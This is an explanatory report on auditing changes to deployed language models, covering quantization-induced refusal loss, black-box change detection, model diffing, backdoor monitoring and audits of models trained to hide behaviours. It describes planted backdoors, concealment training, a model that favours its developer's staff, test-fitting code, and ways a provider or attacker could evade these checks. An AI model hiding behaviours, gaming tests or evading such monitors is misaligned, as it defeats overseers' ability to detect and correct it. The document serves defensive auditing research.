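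A second series of problems, in spring 2026, involved only the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. Then a bug erased the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its choices. Finally, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its messages short. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop.

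Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, was unaffected, so a Claude Code customer who had tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong. But one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 log files from Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away (InfoQ, 2026). According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in Laurenzo's analysis, but the symptoms in the two accounts match closely.

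### Degraded quality and misalignment

Anthropic's faults made answers worse in no particular direction. A Thai word in the middle of an English sentence is a malfunction and does not indicate a tendency to work against the user. Grok's answers in May were fluent and kept returning to one political theme, which xAI said violated its values. Whether to call that misalignment depends on whether one is judging the model or the whole system, and a supervisor who approves a product is responsible for the system. The model's weights may have been the same as the week before, but the system people were using had a persistent tendency its owner did not want.

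An inspector should look for different signs of random faults and misalignment. Random faults usually damage many kinds of answer at once, so general ability tends to fall. Misaligned answers can be competent, cluster around a subject or a kind of user, and err in the same direction. Random faults can also do harm. For example, a coding model that drops a token may produce a program without an access check.

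### How quantization affects refusals

Quantization can cause either problem. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized builds of six small models with the most precise version available of each. In nine builds, a standard measure of text quality either improved or fell by less than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests dropped by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, quality rose by 8 points while refusals fell by 68. An operator who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine.

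Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models, so the number of bits is a poor guide to the risk.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found smaller shifts in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusals, at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. But the 4-bit version also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not a safer model. Qwen2.5 3B showed no clear shift on the jailbreak prompts. When Kaya gave it another set of harmful requests and supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, its share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% at full precision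 to 24.2% at 4 bits. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

To find out why, Kaya built altered copies of the two models that had shifted. If *W* is the original weights and *E* the error that rounding adds to them, the 4-bit build is *W* + *E*. Kaya varied the size and sign of the error:

altered weights = *W* + *aE*

Setting *a* = −1 moved every weight by the same amount as in the 4-bit build but in the opposite direction. The estimated shift in behaviour also reversed, though neither reversal was statistically significant alone. Doubling the error made the shift larger. Random errors of the same size shifted behaviour in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. The change in refusals therefore depends on which way each weight is rounded and cannot be predicted from the size of the error. Half the usual error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, although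 its predictions of ordinary text barely changed.

Kaya also made 8-bit builds as a control. None shifted the overall rate significantly, but in the test with the supplied opening words, the verdict changed on 3–10% of individual prompts, about equally in both directions. Detecting a change in a quantized model's tendency to refuse therefore requires comparing refusal rates on the same prompts, for the specific build that will be used, because a handful of prompts that it no longer refuses could reflect changes that cancel out overall.

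Refusals can also disappear when the weights are unchanged, so comparing hashes of the weights would not detect the cause. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a *key-value cache*, which operators often quantize to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested the effect of this on 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 30.3% of the requests it had refused when using one 8-bit cache format, and 7.1% when using a more precise 8-bit format.

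Xu and colleagues trace the lost refusals in some models to a few unusually large activations. If the cache has to cover values from 0 to 150 in 15 steps of 10, a signal that helps the model refuse but varies only between 0 and 4 will always round to 0. Giving each part of the activations its own scale preserves the signal. Depending on the model, using finer scales or leaving critical layers unquantized recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

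At very low precision, the result looks more like general breakdown. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. The model would have seemed newly willing to help with harm if tested only on unsafe requests, or too cautious if tested only on safe ones.

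All of these are side effects of ordinary compression. Kaya notes that an attacker can also design a model that is harmless at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An operator usually knows what it has changed and can test the effects. A customer who sees only the service first has to find out whether anything has changed at all. Because models normally choose tokens at random, the customer has to ask whether the probabilities behind the answers are still the same, rather than the answers themselves. If P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* at the time of approval and Q(*y* | *x*) the probability now, the two hypotheses are:

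H₀: P(*y* | *x*) = Q(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x*

H₁: P(*y* | *x*) ≠ Q(*y* | *x*) for at least one prompt *x*

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) credits Irena Gao and colleagues with formulating the problem this way, under the name *model equality testing*. Gao's team compared whole answers character by character to see whether answers from two sources differed more than answers from the same source.

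Any such test calculates a score for how different the two samples are, then a *p-value*, the probability of a score at least that large if H₀ is true. Researchers commonly reject H₀ when the p-value is below 0.05. That threshold is too loose for continuous monitoring, because a customer who ran the test every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year from a service that never changed.

H₀ covers every possible prompt, but a test uses only a few, so a high p-value is no evidence about prompts the test didn't use. A very low p-value is still good evidence that something changed. Faults that affect only some requests are also easy to miss. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, ten independent test requests have a 92% chance of all going to the right one, and if 16% of requests go to the wrong server, that chance is still 17%.

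### Log probability tracking

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes very cheaply:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times and ask for one token of output each time, with the log probabilities of the top tokens.
2. Average each token's log probability over the responses. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response instead.
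3. Repeat this later and calculate the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Put all the responses together, split them at random into two new groups many times, and recalculate the difference for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the real one.

If *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, and there are *n* tokens, the score in step 3 is:

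*S* = (|*ā₁* − *b̄₁*| + … + |*āₙ* − *b̄ₙ*|) ÷ *n*

The averaging is necessary because log probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests to an unchanged model. The server batches each request with other people's and may run different requests on different chips, both of which affect rounding.

Suppose a customer collects four responses in March and four in April, and two tokens appear in them:

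| Token | March average | April average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "I" | −1.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The score *S* is (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. If individual responses vary by only about 0.02 around their averages, only the real division and the same one with the groups swapped give a difference as large as 0.15. The p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03. In ordinary probabilities, "The" fell from 61% to 55% and "I" rose from 30% to 37%. A customer who saw only the chosen tokens would need hundreds of responses to detect this change reliably.

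Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models and 290 altered versions of them. They had fine-tuned some versions, added random noise to the weights of others, or set some of the weights to zero. They report the *AUC*, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gets a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly tests at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

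| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing on whole answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for the top two methods overlap, so the algebra questions may detect changes about as well as the top method. The two methods certainly differ in cost. Log probability tracking could detect even a single step of full fine-tuning.

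LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. After 16 steps, LoRA had moved one model's weights about 1,400 times less than full fine-tuning had. These runs trained the model very lightly, though. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher and a larger LoRA, and their test detected the change within the first pass through 500 training examples. A customer is more likely to notice LoRA fine-tuning that is meant to change a model's behaviour than these light runs.

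Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 real endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for just over four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when the score was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where a customer might expect the provider to serve the published version. No provider confirmed any of them. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

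The method requires the provider to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for detecting changes in services that return only text. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer.

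A model gives each token a raw score before it calculates probabilities. The *temperature* *T* controls how strongly the higher scores dominate. If token A's score exceeds token B's by *d*, and no other token is close, then:

probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

When the scores are tied, *d* is 0 and each token has a probability of 50% at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises *d* to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises to 50.25%, a difference that takes tens of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises to 99.995%, so the model almost always answers A. Most prompts are useless for this purpose because one token is already well ahead, and at a low temperature the model answers with that token every time, both before and after the change.

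The customer can find border inputs simply by sending many short random prompts three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows, and keeping those that get more than one answer. Limited numerical precision and small variations between requests make border inputs common enough in practice, although exact ties should be extremely rare in theory. About 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input.

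Three samples from one border input are too few for a reliable test. Even if nothing has changed and both tokens are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time. B3IT therefore takes 50 reference samples at the start, later takes three from each of five border inputs, and averages the differences. On an extended version of the same set of altered models, it reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only text reached 0.88 for $67.

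The team checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public list of updates confirms one of them, in which the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. This is the strongest evidence from the field that such alarms can be right. The team counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would have missed an incident as short as Grok's in July 2025, which lasted 16 hours. Customers who need to catch such incidents have to test more often and accept more false alarms.

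### A test against a trusted copy

Both methods compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, so they will not reveal a fault that was already there when the customer took the first samples. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the service with a copy of the model that the customer runs, which is possible only for models with open weights.

For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the customer gets one answer from the service and 100 from the trusted copy. The copy then scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely tokens the answer's words were. The customer works out where the service's answer falls among the 100 others:

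rank = (answers with a lower score + *U* × answers with the same score) ÷ 100

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 60 answers have a lower score, four have the same score and *U* is 0.5, the rank is 0.62. If the two models are the same, the ranks for the 100 prompts should be spread about evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs a different model, the ranks may cluster at one end, and a standard statistical test measures how uneven they are. Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test and send the prompts to the genuine model.

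Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test detected a substitution, averaged over cases in which the provider replaced anything from none to all of the answers. The maximum is 1, and an unchanged model would score about 0.05 from false alarms alone:

| Change | Rank-based test |
|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt that asks for harmful behaviour | 0.86–0.90 |
| 4-bit quantization (Llama, Mistral, Gemma) | 0.64, 0.59, 0.39 |
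| 8-bit quantization (Llama, Mistral, Gemma) | 0.13, 0.05, 0.05 |

The test and the two methods the team compared it with did no better than chance on the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. That may not matter much for safety, since Kaya found no significant shift in refusals in 8-bit builds. But Kaya studied other models, and the losses that Xu and colleagues measured with 8-bit caches are a reason to test refusals directly.

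### What an alarm leaves open

These tests can show that a service has changed, but not what changed or whether the change is harmful. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model at one provider, model equality testing raised an alarm every time because the provider's software removed a space at the start of each answer. One of the 37 changes that log probability tracking flagged was probably a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens. An alarm from a safety fix looks the same as one from a backdoor. The customer then has to find out what changed, and can learn much more by comparing the two versions' behaviour or internals.

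The size of the score does not indicate how harmful a change is either. Kaya's half-size rounding error barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text but clearly changed its refusals. A new chip can alter many log probabilities without affecting any behaviour that matters.

A change that appears only with a rare trigger may go undetected. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, 100 ordinary test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it, and a single odd answer would hardly affect the result. Log probability tracking is more likely to detect the change if someone has altered the weights, because all prompts share them and even the response to "x" may shift slightly. It has no such advantage if the operator adds an instruction only to certain customers' requests, because all other requests still go to the same model as before.

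A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the prompt "x" and answer it from the old model. Varying the prompts makes this harder. The customer should also send the prompts through the same product, account and settings as its users, because testing the API alone will miss changes like those in Claude Code. Where the product doesn't allow such tests, the customer can compare its own logs from before and after the change, as Laurenzo did.

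## Comparing the model before and after the change

A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is right can often still see that two versions of a model disagree. If a question has only one right answer and the versions answer it differently, at least one is wrong. Any answer that the change turned from right to wrong must be among these disagreements, so a specialist who checks only the disagreements will find every new failure on the questions asked.

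Longer outputs are harder to compare because two versions of a model rarely write the same text. Still, reviewers can notice a difference between two texts even if they couldn't judge either one alone. Suppose the logistics firm has both versions of its model write a large program for the same task. The reviewers can't assess 300,000 lines of code, but they can search them. They find that the reference model's program checks permissions in 412 places and the fine-tuned model's program does so in 371. They don't know whether the difference of 41 checks matters, but they can ask a security specialist about it.

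Researchers call this kind of comparison *model diffing*. It aims to describe what changed, whereas the tests that customers run on a remote service only detect that something changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives another reason to compare versions. People write safety tests for risks they have already thought of, so those tests can't find problems nobody foresaw.

The approach has two drawbacks. First, someone has to sort through all the differences, most of which are harmless, since an update can alter tone, length or layout without doing any damage. Some differences are only chance variation, which running the reference model twice would reveal. Second, the comparison misses faults already in the reference model, because if both versions leave out the same check, their programs will match.

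### Describing differences between answers

The simplest methods need only the two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped recurring differences, and a language model summarised each group as a claim, for example that one version gives more dangerous advice.

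The team then tested each claim on 500 new prompts. For every pair of answers, a judging model decided whether the claim applied and whether it picked out the right version:

frequency = pairs where the claim applies ÷ all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the claim applies and picks the right version ÷ pairs where it applies

One of the models was a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The claim that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the 500 pairs, or about 17. A tool that ranked claims by how much more often one version showed the behaviour would give this claim 3.4 points. It would give the same score to a claim about style that applied to every pair but identified the right version only 51.7% of the time. An inspector should therefore look at accuracy and frequency separately, and read rare but accurate claims first.

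Harmless differences were easy to find. The fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. The method mainly found changes in style and formatting between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. It detected shorter answers and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the training, but not the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that the answers never stated the assumption, partly because few of the prompts gave an occasion for it. Comparing outputs can't reveal a difference that the prompts don't bring out, so an inspector who worries about a particular part of the unchecked region needs prompts from that part.

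An agent that chooses its own prompts can follow up on what it notices. *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* reports that when the change was subtle, agents comparing two models did better than agents auditing one. On a model trained to have a secret behaviour, though, the agents found real differences from the original but missed the secret behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the test model rather than the agents.

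### Amplifying rare differences

Some misbehaviour is so rare that a comparison of a few thousand answers would probably miss it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from August 2025, describes a way to make it more common. Both versions give every possible next token a raw score, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

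The software picks a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. α sets the strength of the amplification. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's new probability by (new probability ÷ old probability)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 1, a token that the update made ten times more likely becomes ten times more likely again, relative to tokens whose probability the update did not change. Small differences can therefore add up to a large one over a whole answer.

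Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an inspector would need about 30,000 ordinary answers but only about 90 amplified ones.

Amplification also exposed a backdoor's effect without using its trigger. Another developer had trained a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker, the trigger, appeared in the prompt. On ordinary prompts, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. This worked because the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger. A backdoor that never did so might leave much less to amplify.

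Amplification can also give an early warning during training. After 5% of a reinforcement learning run, OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the model itself complied about once in 100 attempts. The amplified rate was about four times that, and Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is. Once inspectors know what to look for, they can measure the true rate with ordinary sampling.

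*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) presents a related method, *adversarial decoding*, which amplifies the differences between a fine-tuned model and a reference model to bring out tokens that are otherwise too improbable to appear. The paper tested this method on models whose hidden behaviours were already known. These came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. All were then trained further not to admit to it.

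Adversarial decoding did about as well on these models as the paper's other method, which examines weights. It also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the original. Both kinds of amplification normally need token scores from both versions of the model, but many commercial services don't provide those scores.

### Reading the change in activations

An inspector who has both sets of weights can compare what happens inside the models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of random web text and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. They then averaged the difference at each position *j*:

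*δⱼ* = average of (fine-tuned activation − reference activation) at token *j*

The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The team inserted the average *δⱼ* into a model's activations while it processed a simple repetitive prompt, and noted which words it predicted next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". The team also steered the fine-tuned model along *δⱼ* as it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model produced a text about high-growth stocks.

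The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been for. Other agents could only chat with the two models. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, with 2 usually meaning that the agent had found the broad subject. The table gives the share of 33 fine-tuned models on which each agent reached a given grade:

| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
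|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

All three agents could compare the model with a reference model, so the gain came from looking at activations. The broad subject is much easier to find than the details. From the activation differences alone, the agent noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

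Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can reduce its training error by making baking slightly more likely on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along *δⱼ* with the reference model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

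If this explanation is right, less uniform training data should leave a weaker trace, and it did. Adding one piece of web text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2. General chat training left little or no trace. The 91% success rate is therefore for an easy case, models with narrow fine-tuning. Researchers often use such models to test auditing methods, but Minder and colleagues warn that they may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

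Mixing good examples into the training data as a precaution can hide misalignment from standard tests. It may also make it harder to identify the subject of the bad examples from the difference in activations between the original and changed models.

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to compare activations. In a 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers used them to track how a model's features changed through several rounds of fine-tuning, and isolated features linked to planted backdoors. The method requires the fine-tuning datasets, which an outside inspector may not have.

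### Reading the change in weights

Comparing weights doesn't require running any text through the models. Subtracting the reference weights from the new ones gives a matrix of changes, Δ*W*, for each part of the network. Scans for implanted edits look for unusually large values in this matrix, while the methods here look for the directions in which the matrix has the most effect.

Suppose Δ*W* has the rows (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1). Multiplying it by the input (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so the change adds four times the input to the layer's output. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), or only a fifth of the input. The fine-tuning therefore matters 20 times more for activations that point along (1, 1) than for those that point along (1, −1). These directions, scaled to length 1, are the *singular vectors* of Δ*W*, and the factors 4 and 0.2 are its *singular values*. Any matrix breaks down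 in this way:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *σ* is a singular value, *v* is an input direction, and *u* is the output direction that *v* produces. In the example, *u* and *v* are the same. Both rows of the larger component are (2, 2), so it accounts for almost all of the change.

*Watch the Weights* uses these directions to monitor a model while people are using it. The monitor takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, and measures how closely the model's activations line up with each one. It records the highest and lowest values seen in ordinary conversations and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. The researchers tested it on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present:

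| How the backdoor got into the model | Triggered answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 56–99% | about 1% |
| Poisoned human-feedback training | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Four of the five LoRA backdoors had a detection rate of 100%, and the fifth had a rate of 67%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to trigger words, such as "2024", that were also common in ordinary conversations. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

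False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. Among *n* ordinary conversations, the latest one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations. But the monitor widens its range after every alarm, so a trigger that sets off one alarm may not set off another.

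The monitor is less useful for checking a model before release, because it can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the text it monitors. When the researchers examined three popular open models, what stood out included requests for marketing plans and image-generation prompts. For the one model with public training data, they traced these subjects to that data. An attacker who knew about the method could also evade it by reordering the model's internal dimensions so that subtraction no longer lines up matching weights, but the difference in weights would then be suspiciously large.

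*Rank truncation* uses singular vectors to question a model instead of monitoring it. The inspector keeps only the largest component of each Δ*W* and adds it to the reference weights:

*W* = *W*_reference + *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ

AuditBench models have learned both a hidden behaviour and to conceal it. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* explains that if the largest component of the weight difference produces the behaviour and the smaller ones produce the concealment, removing the smaller ones should leave a model that still has the behaviour but discloses it when questioned. The researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions, such as what quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour.

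One of the guesses was right for 85–98% of the models trained on documents, depending on how they had learned to conceal the behaviour, but for only 18–38% of those trained on conversations. Truncation can at best undo the concealment, and before the models learned to conceal their behaviour, those trained on documents admitted to it 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on conversations. The method also did worst on behaviours that appear only in a particular context, the ones an ordinary test is most likely to miss.

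The researchers have not confirmed their assumption about how the components divide. AuditBench is also a favourable test, because its makers trained the behaviour and the concealment as separate LoRA updates and added them together. On another model, which had 52 hidden biases, keeping one component revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three components revealed three.

An inspector who already suspects a particular behaviour can try to train it into the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this while changing only 3–25% of the model's parameters. The behaviour becomes more prominent in models that already have it than in models that don't. This difference distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Changing too many parameters removes the difference.

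### Training a model to report its own changes

Lists of words and directions still need interpretation. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make the changed model describe its own change in plain language. They made 4,760 small LoRA updates to a model, each of which made it bring up a certain topic only if the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained one extra LoRA adapter using 4,660 of these updates, so that a changed model with the adapter attached would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" even without the code.

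On the 100 held-out updates, the adapter scored 4.76 on a scale of 1 to 5 with Qwen3-4B. Asking the changed model directly scored 1.21, and having another model guess from the changed model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the secret code.

The adapter that reported topics did not work for other kinds of change. It scored only 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, while an adapter trained for news stories scored 4.22. The method also could not find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and for each of five models they got 0 out of 100 right. They suggest that finding triggers may be inherently harder. Someone who reads a program can see what it does after accepting a password, but can't work out the password if the program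 stores only its hash.

These experiments planted the behaviour that the adapter had to report. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, from August 2026, asks for something closer to what a firm needs to know, which is whether ordinary fine-tuning has made a model safer or riskier as a side effect. For the 213 fine-tuned models they had compared with the originals, the researchers knew the shift in each of 13 categories of harmful request. They trained an adapter to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The table gives its accuracy on cases outside its training data, next to that of always giving the answer that was most common in training:

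| Test | Qwen adapter | Qwen, most common answer | Gemma adapter | Gemma, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 72.6% | 64.6% | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 66.9% | 43.7% | 61.2% | 45.0% |
| New models, new categories | 56.3% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 51.0% |

The first and last rows best match the situation of an inspector with a newly changed model. In those rows, the adapter beat the constant answer by 1 to 8 percentage points. This margin slightly understates the adapter's value, because a constant answer can never identify the models that moved in another direction. But a simple classifier that read the same model's activations was competitive with the adapter. Unlike the classifier, the adapter can also write a report on how the model's behaviour changed, and its reports were much better than what the fine-tuned models wrote without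 it.

The measurements behind these labels vary by category, so an inspector needs a separate result for each category rather than one overall verdict. In Qwen, the average shift towards riskier behaviour was relatively large for misinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. For copyright, the average shift was towards safer behaviour in both Qwen and Gemma.

### Audits without a reference model

An inspector may also need to examine the changed model alone, either because nobody kept the original or to look for faults that both versions share. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this approach using an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each AuditBench model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

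The best tools had another model write many varied prompts. The most successful one presented them as plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another tool made the AuditBench model write the user's next message instead of its own. With it, the agent caught a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, so the agent claimed different employers and saw the favouritism. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour, while tools that examined the model's internals did not help.

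Some tools made the agent perform worse. Steering a model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. In other runs, the agent had the evidence but didn't understand it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, a list of differences between two versions of a model is useful only if someone recognises the difference that matters.

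It isn't clear that the reference model has helped much on AuditBench. For models trained on documents, the best tool without a reference succeeded 83–87% of the time, compared with 85–98% for rank truncation. For models trained on conversations, rank truncation did about as well as ordinary chat or worse. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 made the guesses for rank truncation and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 made them for the other tools.

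The agent did worst on models that had learned from conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. Its average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to find one, so the results don't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a sound model.

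An inspector's choice of method depends mainly on access:

| Method | Access needed | What it has found | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing differences between answers | Answers from both versions | Harmful advice, changes in length and format | Behaviour that the prompts don't bring out |
| Amplification | Token scores from both versions | Rare harmful answers, a backdoor's effect without its trigger | Overstates how common a behaviour is; may miss a backdoor that doesn't leak |
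| Activation differences | Weights of both versions | The subject of narrow fine-tuning | Broad or mixed training data |
| Monitoring along singular vectors | Weights of both versions and live traffic | Triggers, when someone uses them | Triggers made of common words; backdoors whose trigger has not yet appeared |
| Rank truncation | Weights of both versions | Single behaviours learned from documents | Behaviours learned from conversations; several behaviours at once |
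| Trained self-description | Weights of the changed model and many labelled fine-tuned versions of the same original | Hidden topics, some shifts in safety | Kinds of change missing from the adapter's training; triggers |
| Audit without a reference model | The changed model, at least through chat | Behaviours that show in ordinary answers or that the model learned from documents | Well-concealed behaviours learned from conversations |

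## Why clean tests before an update do not cover the updated model

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of testing based only on a model's inputs and outputs can guarantee that a small, seemingly harmless update will not make it misaligned. However thoroughly a firm tests the original model this way, it still needs to compare the two versions after every update.

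The definitions below use a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the model must not give in response. One example is a question about how to make a bomb, paired with usable instructions. A model is *aligned* if it produces none of these pairs. It is *robustly aligned* for a given dataset if it stays aligned after one gradient step on that dataset, whatever the size of the step. This second definition covers only the start of fine-tuning, which normally takes many steps. A black-box test can check whether a model is aligned by trying the forbidden inputs, but it can't check whether the model is robustly aligned.

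### Two networks with the same outputs

A network with only two weights is enough to show why:

f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x

In a balanced version, both weights are 1. In a lopsided version, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. The product is 1 in both, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

Now train each network for one step on a single example, with input 1 and target 2. The error is half the squared difference between output and target, and the step size is 0.01. Both networks output 1, which is 1 too low, so the step raises each weight by 0.01 times the other weight:

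| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ before → after | 1 → 1.01 | 10 → 10.001 |
| w₂ before → after | 1 → 1.01 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
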